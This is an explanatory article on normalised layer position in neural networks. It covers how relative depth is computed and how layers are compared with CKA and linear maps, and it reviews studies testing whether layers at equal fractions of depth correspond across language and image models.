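# Comparing neural networks by normalised layer position

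## What is normalised layer position, and why do researchers use it?

Normalised layer position, or relative depth, is a layer's place in a neural network on a scale from 0 at the input end to 1 at the output end. Researchers use it to compare networks that have different numbers of layers. Suppose one team studies a language model with 28 layers and finds that layer 14 is the best place to read off whether a sentence is grammatical. Another team wants to know whether the same holds in a model with 80 layers. Layer 14 of the larger model is less than a fifth of the way through, so it seems a poor match for the midpoint of the smaller one. Dividing the layer number by the total number of layers gives 14/28 = 0.5 for the smaller model. Layer 40 of 80 has the same value, so the second team looks at layer 40.

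Two layers at the same normalised position, such as layer 40 of one model and layer 14 of the other, do not necessarily hold the same kind of information. Testing whether they do requires a way to compare their contents.

### Layers, representations and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of steps called layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, transforms it using weights set during training, and passes on a new list of numbers, called its activations. If a researcher runs a thousand photographs through the network and records one layer's activations for each, the result is a table with a thousand rows and one column for each unit in the layer. This table is the layer's representation of the photographs. Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a separate list of activations for each token, so to get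 one row per text, the researcher has to pick one token, commonly the last, or average over all of them.

Most current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that share one design but have different weights. Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a small network known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Neither part overwrites its input. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set out the arithmetic for the usual design, in which a normalising step (Norm) rescales what each part receives:

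$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$f_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l + a_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + f_l$$

The vector $h_l$ is the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. A layer's contribution is therefore the difference $h_{l+1} - h_l$, and the stream keeps the same width throughout the model.

Residual image networks, or ResNets, work on the same principle. A block computes $x + F(x)$, where $F$ consists of two or three convolutions (small filters that slide across the image). But a ResNet has several stages, and at fixed points between them it shrinks the image grid and increases the number of channels, so the residual stream changes shape. Older image networks such as AlexNet and VGG have no residual stream, and each layer replaces the output of the one before.

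With a representation from every layer, researchers can take a measurement at each layer and plot the values in order. They often measure the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. The curve shows where in the network the property becomes easy to predict and where it becomes harder again.

### Scoring the similarity of two layers

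Comparing layers across networks is harder than it looks. Unit 5 in one network has no special relation to unit 5 in another, and the two layers may not even have the same number of units. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, avoided the problem by comparing inputs instead of units. Take the activations of the two layers for the same $n$ inputs as tables $X$ and $Y$, and subtract each column's mean. The product $XX^\top$ is then an $n \times n$ table that records, for every pair of inputs, how closely their activations in the first layer agree. $YY^\top$ does the same for the other layer. Both tables have the same size whatever the widths of the layers. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well they match:

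$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), gives the plainest reading of the formula: CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, and it runs from 0 to 1. If the same pairs of photographs lie close together in both representations and the same pairs lie far apart, the score is near 1. Rotating a representation or multiplying all of it by a constant leaves the score unchanged. Directions along which the activations vary a lot count for more than directions along which they vary little, so two layers can score highly because they share a few dominant patterns while differing in the fine ones.

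Linear-map error rests on prediction instead. The researcher looks for the matrix $B$ that best reproduces one layer's activations from the other's, and asks what fraction of the variation remains unexplained:

$$\text{error} = \min_B \frac{\lVert X - YB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}$$

This score depends on which representation is used to predict the other. A rich representation may predict a poor one almost perfectly, while the reverse map fails. The score also doesn't reflect how prominent a feature is in the predicting layer, because $B$ can amplify a faint signal as easily as a strong one. Fitting the map requires plenty of data, because if the predicting layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, the map can generally reproduce any target, and a low error on the inputs used for fitting would be meaningless.

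Kornblith and colleagues tested these measures on a case with a known answer. They trained ten 10-layer convolutional networks with the same design but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they then looked for the most similar layer in another. The correct match is the layer in the same position. CKA found it 99.3% of the time, and linear regression 45.4%. All the measures passed the same test on transformers, so linear regression's poor result on small image networks is not a strong reason to distrust linear maps between language models. This kind of test also cannot show that relative depth is better than other ways of pairing layers, because matching by layer number, fraction of depth or block gives the same pairs when two networks share a design.

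### How to read a similarity heatmap

To compare two networks, researchers compute the score for every pair of layers, one from each network, and draw the results as a grid. One network's layers run along the bottom and the other's run up the side, with brighter cells for more similar pairs. (With linear-map error, lower values mean greater similarity.) The brightest cell in each column shows which layer of the network on the side is most similar to that column's layer.

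If the best matches form a straight line from the input corner to the output corner, each layer's best match lies at the same fraction of depth in the other network. If the line bends but never turns back, the matching layers come in the same order in both networks but at different fractions of depth. Large bright squares show runs of layers so similar that the exact match within the square hardly matters. Drawing a grid of 28 by 80 cells as a square stretches both networks to the same length, so readers see the layers compared by relative depth before anyone has argued for that comparison.

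Two heatmaps from Kornblith and colleagues, each comparing a network's layers with one another, show how much the architecture can matter. The heatmap for a 62-layer ResNet has a checkerboard pattern because activations taken just after a block added its output resembled one another, while activations from inside the blocks did not. A researcher who sampled only layers inside the blocks would see little similarity anywhere. They also took a plain convolutional network and repeated its layers two, four or eight times. Doubling improved accuracy, but the longer versions did worse, and in the eightfold network more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. Probes confirmed that accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through that network. Its midpoint is therefore in effect near its end, which is not true of the shallower versions, where accuracy kept rising through the layers.

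### One fraction, three uses

The normalised position of layer $l$ in a network with $L$ layers is $t = l/L$, though some authors divide by $L-1$ or count layers differently. Researchers use it in three ways, each assuming more than the last: to plot networks on a shared axis, to pick a layer, and to claim that two layers correspond.

Plotting came first, and it came from image networks. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, wanted to know how many coordinates it takes to describe a layer's representation without losing much, a quantity known as its intrinsic dimension. They estimated it from distances. For each input they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. In a space of many dimensions these two distances tend to be almost equal, so ratios close to 1 point to a high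 dimension. If $\mu_i$ is the ratio for input $i$, the most likely dimension given $N$ inputs is

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}$$

They computed this layer by layer for fourteen image classifiers: AlexNet, eight versions of VGG and five ResNets, the deepest with 152 layers. The curves had roughly the same humped shape when plotted against relative depth. In the VGG and ResNet families, the estimates rose to a peak of 100 to 120 at a relative depth of 0.2 to 0.4, then fell towards the output. An untrained VGG-16 gave a nearly flat curve, so training produces the hump. Ansuini and colleagues cited a precedent from 2017, when Maithra Raghu and colleagues observed that the similarity between layers depended on relative depth.

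The evidence for a common shape was striking but narrow. It rested on the overlap of the plotted curves, thirteen of the fourteen networks came from two design families, and AlexNet fitted less well. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) later proved, in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next in almost any standard network, because each layer is a Lipschitz map (one that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor) and such maps never increase dimension. The rise in the estimates must therefore reflect something else in the distances between neighbours. The estimates still roughly overlap, but the hump is weaker evidence than it seemed that all these networks first expand the data and then compress it.

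Schulte and Rügamer nonetheless kept the horizontal axis when they redrew the curves, and their stated reason was practical: "To compare models with varying number of layers". This use requires only that the layers have an order, and multiplying by $L$ recovers the original layer number. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models that handle both images and text read values off bar charts, uses the fraction to compare where transitions occur in models with different layer counts. It warns that two layers at the same fraction need not perform identical computations.

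A shared axis can show differences between networks as well as similarities. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) used a new estimator to plot intrinsic dimension against normalised depth for four image classifiers. The curves peaked at 22 to 24% of depth in AlexNet and VGG-16, but at 43 to 47% in two ResNets. These positions are coarse because they measured only at pooling layers, the ends of stages and a few other checkpoints, but the gap is still about a fifth of the network.

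Averaging layer positions over several networks requires a stronger assumption than plotting them does, namely that a position of 0.4 indicates much the same thing in a VGG as in a ResNet. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, trained six image architectures on eleven datasets and recorded where the estimated dimension peaked, using a common scale so that the positions could be averaged. The mean was 0.57 of depth for everyday images and 0.35 for medical scans, and they inferred that medical tasks rely on less abstract features. The contrast is less clear in the individual datasets. ImageNet, the standard collection of everyday photographs, peaked at 0.40, as did three of the seven medical datasets.

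Picking a layer by relative depth assumes that some useful feature of the curve falls at a similar fraction in every network. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, extended the dimension curves to transformers and used them to find the layers with the most information about meaning, such as the category of a pictured object. In image transformers of three sizes, from 76 million to 1.4 billion parameters, these layers were at a dip in the curve after its early peak, at about 0.4 of depth. In transformers trained on protein sequences, the peak was followed by a plateau that covered more than half of the layers, so a single fraction would be only a rough guide. Valeriani and colleagues located the dip by measuring each model, whereas *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) builds a preferred fraction into its rule for choosing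 a layer. It scores each layer by adding measures of the representation's geometry to a depth term based on $d^4(1-d)$, where $d$ is relative depth. This term peaks at $d = 4/5$, where its derivative $4d^3 - 5d^4$ is zero, which means about layer 22 of 28 or layer 64 of 80. The preference for this depth is based on earlier probing studies of transformers, which found the best accuracy in the late-middle layers. The term is weak by design and mostly decides between layers whose geometry scores are nearly tied, but removing it made the choice of layer worse, as did removing any other part of the score.

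To claim that two networks correspond is to assume that every layer $l$ of $L$ matches layer $m$ of $M$ whenever $l/L = m/M$. We call this assumption proportional mapping. Csordás and colleagues tested it on two separately trained language models from the Qwen family. The models had different depths but shared a vocabulary, so both split text into the same tokens. The researchers fitted a linear map from each layer of the shallower model to each layer of the deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth mapped onto each other best, which produced a diagonal on the heatmap. They concluded that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. Two models from one family are more likely to show this pattern, because their developers probably trained them in similar ways.

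A rule based on relative depth can pick the right layer in two models even if their layers at the same relative depth do not generally correspond. Suppose grammatical information is easiest to read at 0.8 of depth in both models, but one finishes assembling words from tokens at 0.1 and the other at 0.4. A rule that picks the layer at 0.8 works perfectly in both, yet their layers at 0.3 are doing different jobs. If proportional mapping held exactly, though, any property that depends only on the representation would peak at the same fraction in both models, so a rule fitted to one would work for the other.

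### The alternatives

There are four main alternatives to relative depth. Matching by layer index pairs layer 14 with layer 14, which makes sense if early processing takes a fixed number of layers regardless of the network's depth. Block matching pairs layers by their stage and their position within it, such as the second block of the third stage in two ResNets. Matching by functional role pairs layers that make the same contribution according to a stated test, such as what stops working when a researcher removes them. Inferred alignment searches for the best path through the similarity heatmap. This path is usually monotone, meaning that it keeps the layers in order but can stretch either network locally.

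## How is the position calculated, and how much do the conventions matter?

There are three natural formulas for normalised layer position. With $l$ as the layer's number, counted from 1, and $L$ as the number of layers, they are

$$\frac{l}{L}, \qquad \frac{l-1}{L-1}, \qquad \frac{l-0.5}{L}$$

The first formula puts the first layer at $1/L$ and the last layer at 1. The second puts them at 0 and 1. The third, the midpoint formula, divides the scale into one slice of width $1/L$ per layer and puts each layer at the middle of its slice, so no layer sits at 0 or 1.

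To match a layer in a 12-layer network with one in a 48-layer network, a researcher calculates its position and then finds the layer with the same position in the larger network. The formulas' matches differ most for layer 1. Under $l/L$ its position is 1/12, or 4/48, so it matches layer 4. Under $(l-1)/(L-1)$ its position is 0, so it matches layer 1. Under the midpoint formula its position is 0.5/12, or 2/48, so it falls halfway between layers 2 and 3.

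| Layer in the 12-layer network | Match under $l/L$ | Match under $(l-1)/(L-1)$ | Match under $(l-0.5)/L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 24 | 22.4 | 22.5 |
| 9 | 36 | 35.2 | 34.5 |
| 12 | 48 | 48 | 46.5 |

The first two formulas differ by three layers at the input end and agree at the output end. For networks with $L$ and $M$ layers, their difference, in layers of the larger network, is

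$$\left(\frac{M}{L}-1\right)\frac{L-l}{L-1}$$

The midpoint formula stays 1.5 layers behind $l/L$ at every depth, so the widest disagreement among the three falls from 3 layers at the start of the network to 1.5 at the end. The size of the disagreement depends on the ratio between the two models' depths. For a 28-layer and a 36-layer model, the first two formulas never differ by more than 0.29 of a layer.

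The right formula depends on what the researcher is comparing. Suppose the 48-layer network spreads the same computation evenly, using four layers for each layer of the smaller network. Then the smaller network's state after layer 1 matches the larger network's state after layer 4, and $l/L$ pairs these two layers. If the researcher is comparing what each layer adds to the residual stream, layer 1's contribution corresponds to those of layers 1 to 4 together, which are centred at 2.5. The formula $(l-1)/(L-1)$ pairs layer 1 with layer 1 of the larger network, which does only a quarter as much of the computation. It is still convenient for plotting because every curve fills the whole axis.

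The first two formulas become the same if the researcher counts the embedding output as layer 0. The embedding is a lookup table that gives each token its starting vector before any layer has run. Counting it gives $L+1$ readings, numbered 0 to $L$, so $l/L$ runs from 0 to 1. This numbering also makes off-by-one errors easy to make. In a saved list of 29 readings from a 28-layer model, the fourteenth item is the output of layer 13.

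In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, the position is $l/(L-1)$ with $l$ counted from 0, which equals $(l-1)/(L-1)$ with $l$ counted from 1. The scale covers only the language layers, 28 in one model and 36 in the other. Both models first pass the chart through a separate vision network, so position 0 comes after a good deal of processing.

### What counts as a layer

Some researchers take one reading after a transformer layer's attention part and another after its MLP. If every layer has both parts, counting them separately makes little difference. The output of layer 14 of 28 becomes step 28 of 56, which is still 0.5 under $l/L$. The choice matters more when the networks being compared have different designs. Some transformers run attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input, so there is no state between them to read. When a network has parallel branches, a researcher can count the steps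 along the longest path or count every component. A block with three convolutions on one branch and one on the other has a depth of three by the first method and four by the second.

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, placed sixteen quite different models on one axis, from BERT and its relatives, which read text in both directions, to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They counted depth in "effective functional units", giving transformer blocks as an example. This excludes positions partway through a block, but researchers must still judge what counts as a unit in each design. ALBERT, one of the sixteen, applies the same block of weights repeatedly. Its base version has a depth of one if a researcher counts distinct blocks and twelve if they count applications. Looped models present the same difficulty.

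The other end of the scale, position 1, is also ambiguous, because most current language models apply one more normalising step after the last layer, and the last reading can come before or after it. Suppose two inputs have the activations (3, 4) and (30, 40), and the step divides each vector by its length. The two are 45 units apart before the step, and both are (0.6, 0.8) after it. A similarity measure based on distances could therefore change sharply at position 1 even though no further layer has run. Wu and Khosla warned that position 1 on their layer-by-layer curves is a normalising step away from the state they used in their main analyses, so the two sets of values may not agree.

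Image networks leave more room for choice because they mix convolutions with pooling layers, which shrink the image grid and have no weights to train. Huang and colleagues counted convolutions, linear layers and one final pooling step. They did not separately count projection shortcuts, the small convolutions that run alongside some ResNet blocks to make the shapes match. This gives AlexNet nine layers (five convolutions, three linear layers and the final pooling step). Its estimated dimension peaked just after the second convolution and the pooling layer that follows it, which puts the peak at 2/9, or 22%. The table applies two other reasonable counting rules to the same peaks.

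| Network | Rule used by Huang and colleagues | Leaving out the final pooling step | Counting every pooling layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2/9 = 22% | 2/8 = 25% | 4/12 = 33% |
| VGG-16 | 4/17 = 24% | 4/16 = 25% | 6/22 = 27% |
| ResNet-34 | 15/35 = 43% | 15/34 = 44% | 16/36 = 44% |
| ResNet-18 | 9/19 = 47% | 9/18 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |

Leaving out the final pooling step moves the peaks by one to three percentage points. Counting every pooling layer moves AlexNet's peak by eleven points and nearly halves its distance from ResNet-34's peak, although the activations and estimated dimensions are the same. A paper that reports a difference of ten points between architectures therefore needs to state its counting rule. No counting rule removes the effect of unequal stage lengths. Both ResNets peak at the end of the second stage, but at different normalised positions.

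### Rounding and interpolation

A calculated match is often not a whole number, so the researcher has to choose a real layer. Rounding to the nearest layer introduces an error of up to half a layer, which is about 1% of a 48-layer network and 4% of a 12-layer one. Always rounding down shifts these matches towards the input. Programming languages also handle ties differently. Python's built-in function rounds 2.5 to 2, because it sends ties to the even number, while C's standard function rounds it to 3. After rounding, a match can also depend on the direction in which it is calculated. Under $l/L$, layer 5 of a 48-layer network corresponds to 1.25 in a 12-layer network, which rounds to layer 1, but layer 1 maps back to layer 4.

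The alternative is to leave the layers as they are and report where something happens in each network. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* reports this as what it calls the relative half-life. The researchers took pairs of charts that differed in one respect, such as the scale of the vertical axis. While a model processed the altered chart, they replaced its activations for the axis region at one layer with those from the original chart, and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards the original answer. The half-life is the first layer where this effect, averaged over questions, has fallen to half its starting value or less. For the axis scale, it was at 22/27, or 0.815, in the Qwen model and 23/35, or 0.657, in the InternVL model.

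Under $l/L$ the same two layers would be at 23/28 and 24/36, or 0.821 and 0.667. The gap between the models would shrink only from 0.158 to 0.155, so the choice of formula has almost no effect on this result. The step between adjacent layers matters more. In the InternVL model, the half-life for the height of a bar was 24/35, just one layer after the half-life for the axis scale. In the Qwen model, the half-life for the height came several layers before the one for the axis scale. The researchers therefore did not claim that models in general measure a bar first and apply the scale afterwards.

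To compare whole curves, they needed values at the same positions in both models. They drew straight lines between neighbouring layers and read off the height at 101 evenly spaced points. If a grid point $d$ lies between layers at positions $d_l$ and $d_{l+1}$, with measured effects $R_l$ and $R_{l+1}$, the value is

$$(1-\lambda)R_l + \lambda R_{l+1}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{d-d_l}{d_{l+1}-d_l}$$

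Neither model has a layer at $d = 0.5$, so interpolation gives the average of the values at layers 14 and 15 in the 28-layer model, and at layers 18 and 19 in the 36-layer one. If the effect were 0.6 at layer 14 and 0.2 at layer 15, the curve would show 0.4, a value the researchers never measured. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* states that interpolation lines up the horizontal axis and does not create a real intermediate layer. Its warning that layers at the same position need not perform identical computations therefore applies to the interpolated curves too.

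The interpolated curves for nine kinds of intervention had an average correlation of about 0.90 between the two models. This is weaker evidence of matching layers than it looks, because curves that start high and end low will correlate even if one of them falls later. The two axis-scale curves, for example, had a correlation of 0.80 even though their half-lives were 0.16 apart. Interpolating to 101 points also adds no information to the original 28 and 36 measurements. It is safer to use interpolation only for drawing. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), which compares models that make predictions from tables of data, plots smoothed curves but calculates all its statistics from the original layers.

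### Coarse grids

Some studies read only a few positions, such as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. In a 48-layer model, this leaves eleven unread layers between neighbouring readings, so these studies could miss a feature that appears and disappears within ten layers.

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, used these five positions in an exploratory part of a study on simulated survey answers. They examined how three language models represent the distance between a person's home and a proposed housing development. Their prompts gave distances of 1/8, 2, 10 and 50 miles, and they tested whether activations differed more when the distances differed more. They then compared the results for questions about housing attitudes with those for control prompts that tested only the distance words.

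Cai and colleagues chose the 75% position in advance as their main test, which stopped them from searching the layers for a favourable result. At that position, the difference between the attitude and control prompts was −0.286 in Qwen, 0 in Phi-4 and 0.171 in Gemma. The other positions showed no consistent pattern either, and every confidence interval included zero. Cai and colleagues noted that the same percentage meant different layer numbers in different models. They may have missed an effect in layers they didn't read, but the test was also weak at every position because four distances give only six pairs to rank.

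The reading at 0% was probably uninformative. The difference there was exactly zero in all three models, with confidence intervals of zero width. This would happen if 0% was the embedding output, because a token's starting vector in these models does not depend on the surrounding text. The attitude and control prompts would then necessarily give identical results at 0%, leaving four useful positions out of five.

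Widely spaced readings also limit the comparison of peaks in the image networks that Huang and colleagues studied. The readings on either side of the peak were at 26% and 68% of the network's depth in ResNet-18, and at 11% and 56% in AlexNet. If each curve has a single peak, it could be anywhere between those two readings. The two ranges overlap, so the gap between the measured peaks, about a quarter of the network, could be much smaller, or larger, if every layer were measured.

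### Averaging over networks

Averaging curves across networks can distort the result more than any choice of formula. Suppose three networks each have a sharp peak of height 1, at positions 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and each curve falls linearly to zero within 0.2 on either side.

| Position | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Network B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
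| Network C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

The average curve peaks at a height of 0.67, a third lower than the peak for any of the networks. Its width at half its height is 0.3, against 0.2 for each network. A reader who saw only the average would conclude that the property builds up and fades more gradually than it does in any of the networks. If the peaks were at positions 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the average would have a plateau at a height of 0.33 between positions 0.3 and 0.7 instead of a peak.

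This error always makes the peak look too low, because the peak of an average curve can never be higher than the average of the separate peaks. The two are equal only if all the curves peak at a common position. *When Does Depth Help?* runs different datasets through one model and measures how far the dimension of the activations expands from the first layer to its peak. It finds the peak for each dataset before averaging, since the peak can come at different layers. A study that compares networks can likewise report the height and position of each network's peak. If the shape of the average curve matters, the researcher can align the networks at a landmark, such as the peak, before averaging.

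Averaging the positions of peaks avoids the loss of height, but the mean can fall far from every network's peak. The four image classifiers in the counting table peak at 22, 24, 43 and 47%. Their mean is 34%, and none of them peaks within eight points of it.

Another problem arises when researchers put the layers of all networks into one pool. Take three networks with 12, 24 and 80 layers, and suppose that the average accuracy of a probe is 90% in the first two and 60% in the third. If each network has equal weight, the overall average is 80%. If each layer has equal weight, the 80-layer network supplies 69% of the data, and the average falls to

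$$\frac{12(0.9)+24(0.9)+80(0.6)}{116} = 0.69$$

A trend line fitted to the pooled layers would likewise follow the deepest network most closely. Pooling also exaggerates the amount of evidence, because neighbouring layers in one network tend to resemble each other. The 116 layers from three networks therefore amount to far fewer than 116 independent observations.

Pooling can mislead even within a single model. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) compares fitting a linear model of GPT-2 small's activations separately at each layer with fitting it once to all the layers together. On new data, the separate fits had a relative error of 0.263, compared with 0.433 for the pooled fit. The pooled fit describes a kind of average layer that matches no actual layer in the network.

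There are standard remedies for unequal group sizes. *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, in which some charts supplied more than one question, calculated its main effects twice, once weighting questions equally and once weighting charts equally. It estimated uncertainty by resampling whole charts, each with all its questions. The two weightings gave nearly identical results, but no chart in that comparison supplied more than two questions. The imbalance is far greater with networks of 12 and 80 layers. The equivalent procedure is to calculate one curve per network, give the curves equal weight and resample whole networks.

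Comparing networks in pairs creates a similar dependence. Wu and Khosla averaged their curves over pairs of models and based the error bands on the variation between pairs. Sixteen models make 120 pairs, but each model appears in fifteen of them, so one unusual model can affect an eighth of the data. The error bands are therefore probably too narrow.

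## Do layers at the same fraction of depth correspond?

Csordás and colleagues ran the most direct test of proportional mapping, although they were studying efficiency. They asked whether a deeper language model uses its extra layers for new kinds of computation or to do a shallower model's computation in smaller steps. They reasoned that if the extra layers did something new, the shallow model's activations would predict only some of the deep model's layers, about as many as the shallow model has.

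They used Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. Both models had to fit on one graphics card, and this pair differed more in depth than any suitable pair of the newer Qwen 3 models. Training the linear maps, 28 × 48 = 1,344 in all, took 80 GPU-days. For the map $f_{lm}$ from layer $m$ of the small model to layer $l$ of the large one, the error is

$$\frac{\lVert h_l^{14B} - f_{lm}(h_m^{1.5B})\rVert_2}{\lVert h_l^{14B}\rVert_2}$$

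A perfect prediction scores 0, and a map that always outputs zero scores 1. The lowest errors formed the diagonal mentioned above, though some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the large model is more likely to be a "stretched out" version of the small one than to do entirely new computations.

That conclusion depends on both how low the errors are and where they are lowest. Suppose the error for some layer were 0.6 on the diagonal and 0.7 everywhere else. The diagonal would still be visible, but the best map would leave 36% of the squared length of the activations unexplained, and that remainder could include a lot of new computation. The maps also ran only from the small model to the large one. If maps in the other direction had much lower errors, that would suggest the large model represents most of what the small one does, and more.

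Csordás and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only one pair of models. Both were Qwen models, so the diagonal could be specific to that family.

### Order and proportion

Residual networks tend to produce smooth heatmaps whatever they compute, because neighbouring layers are similar. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was often close to 1. The two ends of the heatmap are also partly fixed in advance, because both models' activations mostly reflect the current token near the input and the prediction of the next token near the output. If the matching corners are bright and everything between them changes gradually, the bright cells are likely to form some path from one corner to the other.

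A path of this kind shows that later layers in one network match later layers in the other. Proportional correspondence is a stronger claim because it also specifies where each match falls. Suppose the first 15 layers of the 28-layer model matched the first 15 of the 48-layer model one to one, and the remaining 13 were stretched over the remaining 33. The matches would be in order, but layer 15 of the smaller model would match layer 15 of the larger one, not layer 26 as proportional mapping predicts. The correlation between the true matches and the proportional ones would still be 0.98. Neither a glance at the heatmap nor a correlation coefficient is a good test of proportion.

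A fitted curve is a better one. Let $t$ be a layer's relative depth in the small model and $s$ the relative depth of its best match in the large one, and fit

$$s = a + bt + c\,t(1-t)$$

Proportional mapping predicts $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$. Other rules predict different values, shown here for 28 and 48 layers:

| Rule | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Match for layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional mapping | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
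| Same layer index | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 14 |
| Same number of layers from the output | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0 | 34 |
| One to one for 15 layers, then stretched | about 0 | about 1 | negative | 14 |

A researcher can estimate the uncertainty in $a$, $b$ and $c$ by resampling the texts, finding the best matches again and refitting the curve. Csordás and colleagues judged the diagonal from the heatmap and did not report a fit of this kind.

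### Models from different families

Older comparisons offer little help because most of them used image networks, very small language models or copies of a single design. In 2020, John Wu and colleagues found a diagonal between BERT-base (12 layers) and BERT-large (24 layers), but these models also belong to the same family.

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 models with 16 to 80 layers, from five developers. They measured similarity using nearest neighbours because this works for models with different tokenizers. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and recorded the last token's activations at every layer. For each text, they listed the ten other texts with the most similar activations. The similarity of two layers is the average fraction of these ten neighbours that they have in common. Two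 unrelated layers would score about 10/2047, or 0.005.

All 276 pairs of models had a diagonal. To test it, Wolfram and Schein compared the average similarity inside a diagonal band with the average outside it. An ordinary significance test would wrongly treat neighbouring cells as independent, so they built 100,000 scrambled versions of each heatmap out of randomly drawn 5 × 5 blocks. The scrambled heatmaps keep the local smoothness of a residual network but lose the large-scale pattern. For most pairs, no scrambled heatmap had as large a difference between the band and the rest as the real one. The highest p-value was 0.005, or 0.015 with 10 × 10 blocks. The diagonal is therefore not specific to Qwen, and local smoothness does not explain it.

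The test still provides little evidence about proportion, because the band is very wide when the two depths differ. For networks with $n$ and $m$ layers, where $n > m$, the band pairs layer $j$ of the shallower network with layers $j$ to $j + n - m$ of the deeper one. One edge of the band therefore matches layers by index, and the other matches them by distance from the output. The band covers a fraction $(n-m+1)/n$ of the heatmap, which is 61% for models with 80 and 32 layers. A significant result is evidence that corresponding layers appear in the same order in both networks, but it is compatible with all four rules in the table.

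Wolfram and Schein also traced the best match for every layer and reported that it stayed close to proportional in all the pairs. However, they described a different pattern for models of very different depths. The early layers of Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, matched those of the 32-layer Mistral-7B almost one to one, while Llama's middle layers matched a much smaller number of Mistral layers. They wrote that the first 15 to 20 layers of large and small models generally correspond in this way. Layer 15 is at 0.47 of depth in Mistral-7B but 0.19 in Llama-3.1-70B, so proportional mapping would instead pair Mistral's layer 15 with Llama's layer 37 or 38. Without a fitted curve, it is hard to tell how far the typical pair departs from proportional mapping.

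Wolfram and Schein's opening example also departs from proportional matching. For a text about ice-climbing training, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten nearest neighbours. These layers are at 0.31 and 0.48 of depth, and the proportional match for Llama's layer 10 would be Gemma's layer 13. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one text and they did not present layer 20 as the best match. A later pair of layers in the same example, at 0.94 and 0.95 of depth, shared six neighbours. This is what one would expect if the two models' representations developed at different rates in the early layers but matched at similar relative depths by the end.

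### Controls for the heatmap

Wolfram and Schein repeated their comparison with 2,048 strings of 100 random characters, and the diagonal disappeared. Early and late layers all resembled one another because they grouped the strings by their last few characters, while the middle layers of different models showed little similarity. This suggests that residual connections alone don't produce the diagonal, since they are still in place when a network reads random text. The diagonal was also weak when one model read English book passages and the other read their German translations.

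The networks compared on random strings were trained, so that comparison cannot show whether training is necessary. Testing this requires the same heatmap for networks with random weights, which neither Csordás and colleagues nor Wolfram and Schein computed. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026), a small study, shows why such a heatmap could matter. It compared Qwen2-0.5B with the encoder of FLAN-T5-base, using two dozen pairs of related concepts. The table gives the similarity at matching fractions between 0.25 and 0.75 of depth.

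| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

The untrained networks were far more similar by CKA than the trained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit attributed this to a few dimensions with very large activations, which dominate CKA more strongly after training. A high CKA score between two layers may therefore have nothing to do with training. Comparing nearest neighbours gave the expected result, so Wolfram and Schein's choice of measure seems sound. However, Cárdenas Piepereit compared layers only at equal fractions of depth, so the study cannot show whether a heatmap of two untrained networks would have a diagonal of high similarity.

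Searching a heatmap for its best matches introduces another bias. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, considered what happens when two networks are unrelated and every similarity score is noise around an average $\mu$ with spread $\sigma$. If a researcher reports the highest of $M$ scores, its expected value can be as large as

$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

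where $C$ is a constant. Two 12-layer networks give 144 scores and two 80-layer networks give 6,400, so deeper networks can seem more alike merely because there are more cells to search. Their remedy is to shuffle the inputs for one network, so that its activations for one text are paired with the other network's activations for a different text. The researcher then recomputes all the scores, takes the highest and repeats the process many times to see what chance alone produces.

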